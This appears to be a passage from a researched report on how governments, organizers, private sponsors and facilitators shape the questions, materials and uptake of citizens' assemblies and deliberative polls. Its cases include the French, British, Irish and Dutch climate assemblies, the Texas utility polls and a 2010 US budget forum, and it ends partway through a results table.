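# How facilitators, organizers and sponsors influence citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, and what this implies for AI-run processes

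## How a mini-public works and who runs it

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and give their judgement. Public authorities have asked such groups where to build a hospital, whether to change the law on abortion and how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The broadest survey of mini-publics is *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, published in 2020 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers 289 cases between 1986 and October 2019, about half of them local.

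The lottery is meant to avoid the skewed turnout of open meetings. People who come to a town hall open to everybody tend to be older, richer and better educated than their neighbours, and many have a stake in the decision. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in the OECD report's chapter on what makes these processes succeed, describe the lottery as statistically imperfect but better at producing a mixed group than any other way of recruiting.

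Three actors run a mini-public. The sponsor, which may be a government, a foundation or a company, commissions or pays for it. The organizer is the team that designs and runs the process for the sponsor. The facilitator, called a "moderator" in some studies, is the person or system that leads a small-group discussion. The citizens reach the judgement, but other people choose the question, the reading, the speakers and often the form the citizens' answer can take.

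These choices matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies now gather public input on how their own systems should behave, so the sponsor has a stake in the result. Language models are also used in the discussions themselves. *Digital platforms as a new frontier for deliberative democracy* (Paulis, Kies and Östling, 2026) lists automatic moderation, summaries and multilingual support among the uses of AI in public deliberation. Human-run mini-publics provide a baseline because they show how much influence is normal when competent people act in good faith, and which checks reduce it. Without that baseline, any effect of an AI facilitator and any company that pays for a deliberation would look alarming.

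### Assemblies, juries and polls

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public, usually of 50 to 200 people meeting over several weekends, that votes on recommendations. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases with fewer people in less time. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, members answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion and issue no joint recommendation. The averages below come from *Models of representative deliberative processes* and the costs from *Key trends*, both chapters by Česnulaitytė in the OECD report.

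| | Citizens' assembly | Citizens' jury | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 34 | 226 |
| Meeting time | 18.8 days | 4.1 days | 1.6 days |
| First to last meeting | 47 weeks | 5 weeks | under a week |
| Output | Detailed recommendations | Recommendations | Opinions before and after |
| Cost | €1.8 million | €67,000 | No data |

The assembly column is based on only six cases, and people use the labels loosely. The OECD team reclassified five processes as juries although their organizers had called them assemblies. In Britain the word "jury" fell out of favour after several poorly regarded exercises around 2000, which probably explains why later organizers preferred "assembly" for much the same kind of process.

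The format affects how much influence the organizer can have. Members of a long assembly can ask for another speaker, come back a month later with doubts, and rewrite a text they dislike. Participants in a deliberative poll get a weekend and a fixed questionnaire, and Česnulaitytė describes the design as leaving them no room to influence the process. But a poll produces numerical data on every participant, which makes the organizer's influence much easier to measure.

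### One assembly from commission to reply

The Dutch national climate assembly of 2025 is a fairly typical large example. The Dutch cabinet, together with the House of Representatives, chose to hold it, the first national assembly since 2006. The sponsor also sets the remit, which is the question and its limits. In this case it was how the Netherlands can eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate. That wording takes the goal as given and covers only consumption. It leaves out power stations and heavy industry, though a question about them would have been just as legitimate. Guidance for sponsors reproduced by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warns against leading participants toward an answer and recommends building the trade-offs into the question.

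The organizer usually recruits members by lottery, and 59% of the OECD cases did this in two stages. Invitations first go to a large random sample, from about 2,000 people in a small town to about 30,000 for a national process. A second draw among those who say yes then fills quotas, which set a minimum or maximum number of seats for people of a given age, sex, region and income or education. Whoever writes the quotas must also decide whether they should cover opinions. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change, while the French convention of 2019–20 used only demographic quotas. In the Dutch case, a lottery picked 175 members. The minister's letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2025) names Nienke Meijer as the independent chair. She said that the group was meant to include both activists and sceptics, according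 to DutchNews.nl's *Climate panel calls for action on food waste and train tickets* (2025).

The organizer then picks the experts and prepares briefing materials, the written or filmed information that participants receive beforehand. Sometimes an advisory group of experts and interested parties from opposing sides checks both. Preparation took twelve weeks or more in about half the cases for which the OECD has data. Experts appeared in 79% of the processes with records on learning, and 48% sent reading before the first meeting, but only 35% gave participants the right to request information or speakers. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė call the choice of speakers and priority reading "arguably the most challenging design element". It is also where citizens with no prior knowledge depend most on someone else's judgement.

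Most of the talking happens in small groups, where the facilitator decides who speaks next, when to press a point, when to move on and, often, what goes on the flip chart. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė argue that facilitators should keep their own views to themselves, have no stake in the outcome and work independently of the authority. The OECD team, which produced the largest comparative survey, collected no data on what facilitators did. In the German planning cell, an older format of about 24 people, small groups talk without a facilitator, which saves money but lets confident speakers dominate.

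Practice varies more in drafting the proposals than at any earlier step. In many cases citizens seem to write most of the proposals themselves, without anyone editing them. The secretariat of the Irish assembly of 2016–18 wrote the report, then sent it to members for comment and approval. In France legal experts helped members draft proposals so that these could go straight to parliament, though a lawyer who makes a proposal workable may also narrow it.

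The Dutch members wrote 23 recommendations. CE Delft, a research institute commissioned to estimate the effects of all 23, reports in its *Impact Assessment of the National Citizens’ Assembly on Climate Advice* that 13 passed with more than 75% support. The organizer or sponsor normally chooses the threshold before anyone knows which recommendations it will exclude. Česnulaitytė reports that assemblies most commonly vote by simple majority, and some of the other ten might have passed under that rule.

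Uptake is what the sponsor does with the recommendations, and it returns the decision to the politicians. The assembly handed over its advice on 1 December 2025, and the government had six months to respond. The ministers who accepted the advice were caretakers, but the incoming cabinet would judge it (EP Groningen, *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*). The Dutch cabinet's reply, *Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat Reactie van het kabinet op het advies* (2026), came out on 29 May 2026, just inside the limit. The government, the House and the assembly are due to meet for the last time in November 2026, and Mehr Demokratie's *'Your voice has been heard'* describes plans for the members to monitor progress for another year.

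Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on whether sponsoring authorities followed the advice for only 55 cases, less than a fifth of the collection. The authority carried out more than half the recommendations in 76% of these cases and none in 11%. That is a respectable record, but the true rate is probably lower, because authorities that shelved a report had less reason to track its implementation.

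### What each actor can gain

Evidence on the motives of these three actors is thin, so what follows is mostly an inference from their positions.

A government that sponsors an assembly can gain public backing for a policy it already favours, protection from criticism over an unpopular one, or more time before it has to decide. The guidance that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce rules out deliberation where a solution "has already been decided" and the public would serve as a rubber stamp, which suggests that some sponsors are tempted to use it that way. Milder versions are common and need not be cynical. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the European Commission will use the 23 recommendations of a panel of about 150 citizens to build on a democracy initiative it had already presented. A sponsor in that position would find it easier to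 use recommendations that fit its programme than ones that reject it. A company that sponsors an assembly has a more direct stake, because the recommendations may cost it money or restrict its product.

Organizers depend on sponsors for work. Private firms that specialize in participation delivered 37% of the OECD cases, and non-profit organizations delivered 29%. A firm that wants another contract has reason to write a report the sponsor can use and to avoid embarrassing the sponsor. Many organizers also believe in deliberation, which can give them a different motive, to seek agreement, visible impact and contented participants. Outside evaluation rarely checks either motive. Of the cases that were evaluated, 67% used an anonymous survey of participants and only 7% had an independent evaluation. Participants can report whether they felt respected, but a survey of them won't reveal which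 experts the organizer left out, because they cannot know this.

The facilitator has the least to gain financially and the closest contact with the group. She may have an opinion on the topic, but I suspect the pressure on her is more often practical. She has forty minutes to fill in a template before the plenary session, so her job is easier if the group agrees early. This can favor an early proposal that sounds moderate, even if nobody intends it to.

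The same group sometimes fills all three roles. Most deliberative polls have had no government backing, and researchers have run them as academic experiments. The sponsor and organizer may then be the same team, with a professional interest in showing that deliberation changes minds.

### What counts as influence

Deliberation is supposed to change opinions. If a participant learns that a policy costs twice what she thought and stops supporting it, the process has worked as intended. So the difference between opinions before and after can't be used to measure influence. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg 2013), a review of the psychological research, points out that manipulation by powerful actors also changes opinions, and that a group whose opinions don't change may still have reasoned well. It calls for researchers to study the process that produced the change.

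Influence, as the term applies here, is the difference between the result a mini-public reached and the result it would have reached under another equally defensible choice of question, sample, material, expert, facilitator or wording. Write Y(a) for the result under the choice that somebody made, for example the share of members who support a tax after discussion, and Y(b) for the result under the alternative, with everything else the same. Then:

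influence of the choice = Y(a) − Y(b)

opinion change = Y(a) after discussion − Y(a) before discussion

Suppose that two groups with different facilitators both start with 40% in favour of the tax, and that one ends at 60% and the other at 52%. Both changes may be healthy, but in this invented example the choice of facilitator accounts for the 8-point difference between them. Real groups would also differ by chance, so a researcher would need many of them to measure the facilitator's effect.

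The options being compared need to be equally defensible. An assembly that heard only astrologers would vote differently from one that heard climate scientists, but we would learn nothing from that about the organizer who invited the scientists. A workable test is whether informed people on opposing sides would have accepted either option as fair before they knew the result. They will sometimes disagree, and then the size of the influence is in dispute too.

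Influence, as defined here, need not be intentional. Even a scrupulous organizer has influence, because somebody has to choose the question and no choice is neutral. It is therefore more useful to compare the influence of different arrangements than to look for one with none. It also matters whether the influence is directional, meaning that it moves results toward a particular option. A lively facilitator might instead make everyone's opinions change more, whichever side they started on.

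In 2026, a South Korean parliamentary committee surveyed 300 citizens immediately before and after their discussions on climate targets. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *탄소 감축 ‘더 빨리·더 많이’…시민 78% ‘조기 감축’ 선택* reported that support for making the larger emission cuts early rose from 51.2% to 77.9%. Some of this 26.7-point change in opinion may be due to influence, but nobody can calculate how much without a second group that heard other speakers or read other material.

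Myers and Mendelberg discuss an analysis of 65 questions from several deliberative polls, which found no general shift to the left but did find a shift toward more egalitarian, cosmopolitan and collective-minded answers. This shift could reflect a lean that organizers share or the effect of listening to strangers. Pooling the polls doesn't show which explanation is right, because they all used the same basic method and there was no alternative to compare it with.

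The evidence is uneven because measuring influence requires a comparison, and some comparisons are easier to make than others. A single event may have twenty small groups with different facilitators, so researchers can randomly assign people to groups and compare the results. But everyone in the room gets the same remit and briefing book, and usually hears the same experts. To measure the influence of these, researchers would have to run the event twice or split it, and sponsors rarely pay for that. The choices that reach every participant are therefore the hardest to test, and the sponsor and the organizer make most of them.

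## Governments that set the question and choose which recommendations to adopt

A government that sponsors a mini-public writes the remit before the members meet and later decides which of their recommendations to carry out. The members have little say in either decision. There is no second assembly for comparison, so the evidence comes from researchers who watched assemblies, surveyed their members or spent years following individual proposals through town halls and parliaments.

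### How a question limits the answers

The assumptions in a remit are less visible than its subject but can matter more. A question such as "How should the country reach this target?" invites a list of measures. A member who thinks the target is too weak, or that the country should not have one, can say so at her table, but the agenda has no slot for her view and the organizer has probably invited no speaker on it.

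Sponsors can also rule subjects out by not mentioning them or by telling the organizer to drop them. A short timetable has much the same effect. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* that two assemblies on electoral reform had six weekends for learning and six more for deliberation. Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, had six weekends in total to cover subjects that included car use, heating, diet and electricity. In that time, members could choose among options that experts had prepared, but they had little chance to work out their own.

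It also matters who may change the remit once members have learned about the issue. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) compares the British assembly with the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20 on this point. In their terms, organizers close a discussion down when they put expert opinion first and leave citizens little room for their own knowledge, and open it up when they let citizens steer the topics, speakers and proposals.

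### Three remits

| | France, 2019–20 | United Kingdom, 2020 | Ireland, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice" | Meet the target of net zero emissions by 2050 | Five topics, one of them climate change |
| Who set it | The government, in negotiation with a civil society group | Six committees of the House of Commons | Parliament |
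| Time | Seven sessions over nine months, and an eighth later | Six weekends | One assembly's time, shared among the topics |
| What members could change | Topics, speakers and parts of the programme | Additions, mostly in the last weekend | A members' group commented on meeting plans |

The French question arose from the Yellow Vests protests, which began over a planned increase in the carbon tax and grew into a wider revolt against Parisian elites. The government negotiated the wording with Gilets Citoyens, a civil society group, and gave the group a role on the committee that ran the convention. Demski and colleagues argue that the words "at least", the near date and the mention of social justice gave members room to go further than the target. They link this freedom to proposals for a law against ecocide (the severe destruction of nature) and for heavy regulation of advertising.

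While the committees were preparing the assembly in Britain, Theresa May's government published legislation that raised the country's commitment from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero by 2050. Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas as the country still emits. The people shaping the assembly tied it to national policy so that its advice would be practical. The members therefore had to say how to reach the target, and the agenda gave them no early chance to question the date.

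Ireland's parliament gave its citizens' assembly a list of subjects that included both climate change and abortion. Such a list limits how much time each subject can have, and a subject that parliament leaves off gets none. Elstub and colleagues report that representatives of the members could comment on the itinerary, the proposed speakers and the time for each area. Consulting representatives was quick, but it gave a few members more say than the rest.

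The wording of the question does not explain everything. The British question never mentioned fairness, yet members made it one of their main considerations, perhaps because speakers raised it or because most people judge policies that way. The two climate assemblies also had different budgets, about €5.4 million for the French and £560,000 for the British, and different purposes. Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes the French convention as a political chamber and the British assembly as a source of information for one. Any difference in results could come from budget or purpose as easily as from the question.

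### What members could not discuss

The six committees gave the organizer, a charity called Involve, a list of topics and told it what to cut if time ran short. Freight transport, green investment, direct industrial emissions and consumption emissions (those produced in other countries to make the goods Britain imports) were all low on the list. Consumption emissions were an odd gap because the assembly spent part of its time on "what we buy".

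Several members asked why freight was missing, and others asked the same about tidal and wave power. According to the researchers' field notes, lead facilitators often blamed a lack of time. For freight, that was only part of the explanation, because the committees had decided beforehand what to leave out.

In the final weekend, members could put forward their own recommendations, and two of these called for net zero before 2050. Neither won a majority. Informed citizens could have been content with 2050, but the programme could also have influenced the vote. According to Demski and colleagues, no speaker had presented evidence for an earlier date, and the whole programme presupposed the official one. Only a second assembly with an open date could show which explanation is right.

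Members backed 39 additional statements during that weekend. Without further evidence sessions or help with drafting, members mostly repeated points from earlier discussions. Topics that members add at the end are voted on with little deliberation. The recovery from Covid-19 got more deliberation because the organizers took up the members' suggestion and added it to the programme.

Earlier in the process, the organizers had split the assembly into three topic groups to get through the agenda, and experts had written the future scenarios on which each group voted. One member refused to take part in the first vote because "I didn't own what was being asked of me". Surveys also found that members' sense of influence over the decisions fell. When asked whether they had influenced the decisions, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), members averaged 2.12 after the first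 weekend and 3.01 after the third. The third weekend combined separate groups with ready-made scenarios, so the survey can't show which of the two bothered members more.

French members had more success in changing the programme. The organizers had scheduled a discussion of the carbon tax, the measure behind the protests, but dropped it after some members objected. Members also asked for a session on the pandemic and got one. But some who wanted to discuss the purpose of the economy did not come close to producing a recommendation. Demski and colleagues put this down to the complexity of the topic and a lack of support for exploring it. They say that they favour public participation and that their paper is a reflective account of two cases, which calls for some caution about how much they attribute to design.

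### From "no filter" to the climate law

In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the convention's proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. That October his prime minister had to explain to the members that government and parliament would keep their constitutional roles. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, treats the episode as a warning about states making promises they cannot keep.

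The members delivered their proposals on 21 June 2020, according to CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), a notice from the advisory council that hosted them. Eight days later, Macron responded to the 149 proposals and turned down three, which he called his "jokers". Sources differ on what he promised for the other 146. In Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a member of parliament described him as ready to open a discussion "without filter". The International Energy Agency's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* records a commitment to implement them. The first is a much weaker promise and is closer to what happened.

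By December 2020 the government's tracking website listed 51 measures as wholly or partly implemented. Cdurable.info (2020) reported that Réseau Action Climat, a network of French climate groups, reviewed the list and concluded that about 30 of the measures fell well short of what the members had asked for. For instance, the members wanted an extra €1.1 billion a year for railways until 2027 and a cut in value added tax on train tickets from 10% to 5.5%. The Senate voted for the tax cut at first reading, against the government's advice, after similar amendments from deputies had failed.

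Counts of how many proposals reached the climate bill come mainly from campaigners. Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* puts the number at 46, including 17 that appeared only in part. Parliament adopted the law in July 2021, and critics complained that it discarded or weakened many of the proposals. The referendum never took place, although it was meant to be one of the convention's most visible results, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers.

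The fullest count comes from a more recent paper, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form. Demski and colleagues, citing an earlier version of this research, add that the government had abandoned or not yet implemented 22%. These figures don't account for the remaining 7%.

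The counts differ partly in what they cover. Extinction Rebellion UK looked at one bill, although the government could also act through budgets and regulations, and later counts include measures that took years. The largest disagreement is over modified proposals. France acted on 71% of the recommendations if these count as successes and 20% if they don't. *Nástroje deliberativní demokracie*, a diploma thesis at Charles University in Prague, examined a selection of proposals and found that lawmakers had changed most of them in ways that limited their original purpose, which gives some reason to prefer the lower count.

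Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred recommendations that relied on incentives to those that relied on regulation, and that it responded more readily to detailed ones. They think the convention had more effect than people generally assume, noting that several of its ideas were not part of political debate before it met. The European Climate Foundation originally commissioned the study and also funds the network that published it, which exists to improve climate assemblies. These ties are a reason to read the interpretation carefully, although the 20% figure is not favourable to the convention.

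The members graded the government's response at their last meeting, held by video in February 2021, before the law passed. The news article *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (Myers, 2021) reported an overall mark of 3.7 out of 10 and 2.5 for the chance of reaching the 40% target. Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site, gave the overall mark as 3.3 and listed marks by theme, from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance. The two reports may have used answers to different questions. About 120 of the 150 members took part. Low marks are no surprise, since they were judging the treatment of their own work, but they had spent months on the details and were well placed to notice when a minister had kept a proposal's title and changed its content.

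### Which proposals governments pick

The best quantitative evidence on whether governments choose systematically comes from Spain. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed proposals from 39 local processes held in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The researchers drew up to 20 proposals at random from each process, 611 in all, and used documents and 162 interviews to establish what had become of them by 2014. They removed cases in which important informants contradicted one another, which left 571 proposals.

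Town halls had fully implemented 35% of these proposals, modified or partly implemented about 31%, and rejected or ignored a similar share. A regression then estimated how much each feature of the town, the process and the proposal changed the odds. The table gives the predicted chance that a town hall would fully implement a proposal.

| Feature | Proposals with it | Proposals without it |
|---|---|---|
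| Full support from governing politicians and the responsible civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| Comes from a participatory budget, in which residents allocate public money | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were also about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones. Outside funding lowered the risk of rejection by 15 points. A town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no detectable difference. Font and colleagues conclude that councils listen selectively to inexpensive demands that suit them, and that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead anyway.

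That last point changes how to read any adoption rate. Suppose that a council carries out 66 of 100 proposals and had already planned 50 of them. Its adoption rate is 66%, but the process changed only 16 decisions:

effect on policy = proposals adopted − proposals the sponsor would have adopted anyway

The numbers are invented, and no study here measures the second term directly. The OECD's uptake figures have the same weakness. A sponsor can score very well on uptake by writing a remit around its existing programme.

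The Spanish study also has limits. Most of the processes it covered were participatory budgets, planning exercises and advisory councils, with few of the features of a mini-public. To decide which proposals were challenging, Font and colleagues relied mainly on interviewees who already knew what had happened to each proposal. An official who had rejected a proposal may have remembered it as more radical than it was. The researchers also suspect that they missed the worst processes, which leave no records, so the true adoption rate may be lower.

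Evidence from national assemblies points the same way but is less precise. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, finds that national climate assemblies have so far had limited influence on policy. It suggests that governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their normal procedures. This difficulty would lead governments to adopt recommendations selectively even without bad faith, because officials can most easily adopt those that resemble work already in progress.

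### Narrow and broad remits

People who advise sponsors disagree about how broad an assembly's remit should be. Some prefer a narrow remit, arguing that a government is more likely to answer a specific question it needs to settle. They can cite Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, where voters could decide each issue in a referendum. Others prefer a broad remit because they worry about capture, in which an interested party controls the result. If a government chooses a small enough question, it has already made the important decisions and the members only fill in the rest.

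Britain's assembly supports the case for narrowing. The subject was so large that the organizers split members into topic groups, and only about 36 people voted on some recommendations. Civil servants told Elstub and colleagues that this made it hard to win support for the results. One imagined a minister dismissing a proposal because "17 out of 30 people said they voted for it". The assembly also produced 50 recommendations, and a long list makes it easier for a government to act on a few and keep quiet about the others. The Spanish data offer weak support for this last point. The number of proposals made no significant difference in the main analysis, but it did once Font and colleagues left out the participatory budgets.

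Yet critics also called the same assembly too narrow. Before it opened, Marijn van de Geer of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion complained that it was starting with one hand tied behind its back (van de Geer, 2020, *The Citizens' Assembly on climate change is starting with one hand tied*). The two complaints are compatible because the assembly covered a very broad range of topics but gave its members very little freedom to question the goal. A sponsor could do the reverse and give members a small subject, such as home heating, with permission to reject the government's target for it. Members could then deliberate properly, and the remit would still be awkward for a government that wanted a particular answer.

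The British assembly was closely linked to official policy, but Demski and colleagues record no formal response from the committees or the government. The committees did endorse the report and open further inquiries. France's more open convention led to a law, but politicians disliked the more ambitious proposals and altered many of them. The two assemblies differed in too many ways to tell how much of this was due to the remit, and a presidential promise probably mattered more.

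A broad remit makes it harder for a sponsor to fix the answer in advance, but it also gives the sponsor more recommendations to choose from. The Spanish results suggest that officials will choose the ones they already liked. Without limits on that choice, a broad remit may simply move the sponsor's influence from setting the question to deciding which recommendations to adopt.

### Safeguards

The first remedy is to let members amend the question. Elstub and colleagues propose that the sponsor set a broad subject on which it really wants advice, and that members choose their priorities within it after an introductory weekend. Their surveys suggest that members would be ready, since they reported learning most in the early stages. A regional climate assembly in the north of England let participants decide which aspects to cover. A permanent council of citizens in German-speaking Belgium goes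 further and chooses the topics for new assemblies.

These examples show that members can set an agenda, but it's unclear whether governments then adopt more of the results, because nobody has compared similar assemblies with and without the second step. Members might also choose too many priorities, spend so long choosing that they have little time to deliberate, or choose priorities the sponsor can't act on. French members used their freedom to remove the carbon tax from the programme, which would have disappointed a sponsor that wanted informed advice on that tax.

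A duty to respond in writing addresses the risk that a government will say nothing once an assembly ends. The Dutch cabinet met its deadline, while the British assembly got no formal reply. Even a prompt reply guarantees little, since Macron replied to the French assembly within days and arguments over the dilution of its proposals lasted for years. A written reply can still put the government's reasons on record. Font and colleagues accept that an authority may have sound grounds for rejecting or changing a proposal, and so consider a public explanation crucial. To be useful, the reply has to address each recommendation separately and distinguish "adopted" from "adopted with changes". Someone other than the government should check it, as the dispute over the 51 French measures shows.

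Follow-up sessions let members do some of that checking. The French mandate provided for a final meeting at which the 150 members would respond to the government on substance and timetable (Terra Nova, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, quelques enseignements pour l’avenir*, 2020). The parliamentary committee handling the climate bill postponed its examination and the deadline for amendments until after that meeting, and heard members in person (Assemblée nationale published the record). The members also founded an association, Les 150, to follow each recommendation. These steps gave members publicity and access to lawmakers. It is unknown whether they saved any proposals, and complaints about the final law suggest they didn't save many. Giraudet (2022), who led a research team that observed the convention, wants a stronger commitment structure for handling proposals afterwards.

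The participatory budgets in the Spanish study come closest to a test of such commitments. Participants often oversee how officials carry out the decisions, and Font and colleagues suspect that officials are less selective when somebody is watching. But the council has also set the money aside before anyone makes a proposal, which removes the most common excuse for refusing. The study can't separate the effect of oversight from the effect of having the money set aside.

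## Private sponsors with a stake in the outcome

Companies and private foundations also pay for public deliberation, sometimes on questions where they have a stake in the answer. In the late 1990s, eight American electric utilities ran deliberative polls on their own power supply, and regulators and environmentalists welcomed the results. But when a group of foundations paid for a national discussion of the US federal budget in 2010, critics called it rigged before it began.

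### The Texas utility polls

Electric utilities in Texas were regulated monopolies at the time. Each had to give the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, a plan for meeting future demand, and had to take customers' preferences into account. Companies had tried focus groups and open meetings, but according to *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999), the focus groups were too small to be representative and the meetings drew mostly people with a lot at stake. By 1998, according to a University of Texas at Austin announcement (1998), the requirement was stricter, and utilities had to consult scientific samples of people who had first had a chance to learn about the issue.

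Central Power and Light held the first poll in Corpus Christi in June 1996. Jones, a communications consultant for the company's parent, Central and South West, gives the company's side in *Educated Opinions* (1997). The idea came from Dennis Thomas, a former chairman of the commission who was by then a consultant to the company. The company itself set the four options: build fossil fuel plants, build renewable plants, buy power from elsewhere, or help customers use less.

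The company had less control over the rest. An advisory committee reviewed the survey questions, the briefing materials and the format of the meeting. Its members included environmental groups, consumer advocates and potential competitors, many of whom regularly intervened in cases before the commission. The team rewrote the briefing several times before all of them accepted it as fair. Researchers from the University of Texas supervised the poll, and professional moderators from outside the company led the small groups. Up to 120 company employees helped to run each event.

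Seven other utilities had held polls by October 1998, with about 170 to 230 customers at each. The table combines figures from Luskin and colleagues and from the University of Texas. The last three rows use an index from 0 to 1 that averages answers to several questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay something extra for renewable energy (average of eight polls) | 52% | 84% |
| Utility should use more renewable energy (Houston) | 51% | 76% |
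| Utility should offer more efficiency programmes (Houston) | 48% | 64% |
| Support for building fossil fuel plants (Corpus Christi) | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Support for using renewables (Corpus Christi) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Belief that competition between utilities is good (Shreveport) | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Before the weekend, a majority in Houston were unwilling to pay anything extra for renewables. Afterward, a majority said they would pay at least $6.50 a month. But most customers had arrived wanting renewables to be the utility's first choice, and *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that this share fell in many of the polls, sometimes steeply, while the share who put efficiency first rose in all of them. Luskin and colleagues think that participants learned what renewable energy cost and how unreliable it could be. They still wanted it in the mix and would pay for it,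 but no longer expected it to be enough on its own.

The fall in support for competition would have suited a monopoly. It occurred in all three early polls, where the briefing and the experts barely discussed competition. In the five later polls, where they discussed it directly, opinion moved in no consistent direction. A sponsor could benefit from a shift like the early one without having planned it, and an advisory committee focused on the main question could easily miss it.

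The polls had other weaknesses. Only about 8% of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, and no control group answered the same questions without deliberating. But eight polls gave similar results even though the speakers changed. Of the 231 experts who appeared, 141 did so only once, so a few charismatic speakers are unlikely to have produced the shift. The similar results don't rule out the sponsor's influence, though, because a utility paid for every poll.

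Utilities then began to include renewable energy in their plans and to spread the cost over all customers. When Central Power and Light faced a challenge to its plan to charge customers 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm, it surveyed the Corpus Christi participants again, more than a year after the event, and they found the charge acceptable. Pat Wood, the commission's chairman and an appointee of Governor George W. Bush, had regarded wind power as something for Californian tree-huggers. He told Galbraith and Price (2013), whose book traces the history of Texas wind power, that the polls had opened his eyes. In 1999 the legislature opened the retail market to competition and required sellers to get about 3% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2009.

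It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. In *Listening to Customers*, Lehr and colleagues count more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity after the polls, but write that it would be "disingenuous" to credit the polls alone with the new rules. Bids for renewable projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* adds that technology improved and that ranchers and oil producers saw a chance to profit from wind. Three of the four people who wrote *Listening to Customers* had helped run the polls, and a federal renewable energy laboratory published it, so their caution about the polls' effect is more convincing than their praise for the method.

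### Why opponents accepted the Texas result

The sponsor probably had little to lose. A company manager told Jones that it had no position to sell. A sponsor would say this whether or not it was true, but the claim was plausible here because customers would pay for whichever plants the regulator approved, and all four options left the utility in business.

The utility also couldn't hide unwelcome results, because it had to file a report on them and commissioners sat on the panels. Wood told the Corpus Christi audience that the company knew the commission would be watching whether it had listened. A company faces no such pressure when it pays for a deliberation without a regulator awaiting the results, as AI developers have done with their own models.

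Lehr and colleagues credit the advisory committees with giving opponents a say before anyone knew the result. The committees approved the materials, the questionnaire and the expert panels. They required only that every viewpoint appear, so members did not have to agree on energy policy. Advocates also made their case outside the official programme. Karl Rábago, a former commissioner who attended for an environmental group, flew a kite at lunchtime in Corpus Christi as a hint about wind power.

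The Environmental Defense Fund praised the Houston poll, but this is weak evidence that the process was fair, because the poll had given the group much of what it wanted. The committee members from the oil industry and large industrial users provide stronger evidence, since they also agreed beforehand that the materials were fair. Lehr and colleagues say that nobody seriously questioned the legitimacy of the process, though some doubted that opinions would last or that customers would really pay.

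### Our Budget, Our Economy

On 26 June 2010 AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit that ran large public meetings, brought together more than 3,000 people in 19 American communities to discuss the national debt. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the W.K. Kellogg Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation funded the event (MacArthur Foundation, *Americans Come Together to Send Strong Message to Congress about Fiscal Future*, 2010). AmericaSpeaks registered volunteers through a website and hundreds of local groups, then tried to balance the mix of participants. Because it did not use a lottery, the event was not a mini-public in the strict sense.

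Participants sat at tables of eight to ten with a facilitator and a workbook of 42 spending cuts and tax increases. They were asked to cut the annual deficit projected for 2025 by $1.2 trillion, or about half. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2010) acknowledge in *The Difference that Deliberation Makes* that this frame was narrow from some points of view. The workbook offered no option to accept higher deficits, although participants could propose their own measures or miss the target.

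Five days before the event, the economist Dean Baker attacked it in *America Speaks Back* (2010). He described Peterson as a billionaire who had spent decades trying to cut Social Security, the public pension, and Medicare, the health programme for older people. He called the event a "propaganda exercise" and argued that its framing "virtually guarantees" that most participants would choose big cuts to both. His evidence was mostly about what the guidebook left out. It didn't explain that American health costs were driving the long-term deficit, or that the average hourly wage would buy about 20% more by 2025, which might make a small tax increase easier to accept. His research centre, CEPR (2010), later added that the organizer had ruled out health care reform and had greatly underestimated what a tax on financial speculation could raise.

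AmericaSpeaks could point to an advisory committee of about 30 experts, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, who had vetted the workbook. But membership did not imply approval, since Common Dreams' *Peterson's "Rigged" Drive to Cut Social Security* (2010), a press release, listed one member, Barbara Kennelly, among the critics. An opponent, Campaign for America's Future, reported the organizers' most direct reply. After protests from the Economic Policy Institute and the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the organizers assured the audience that they did not put deficit reduction ahead of economic stimulus. Campaign for America's Future complained that they then spent most of the day on deficits.

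The results did not fit the prediction well. *Finding Common Ground on Our Fiscal Future* (2010), the organizer's interim report to Congress, gives these shares:

| Option | Support |
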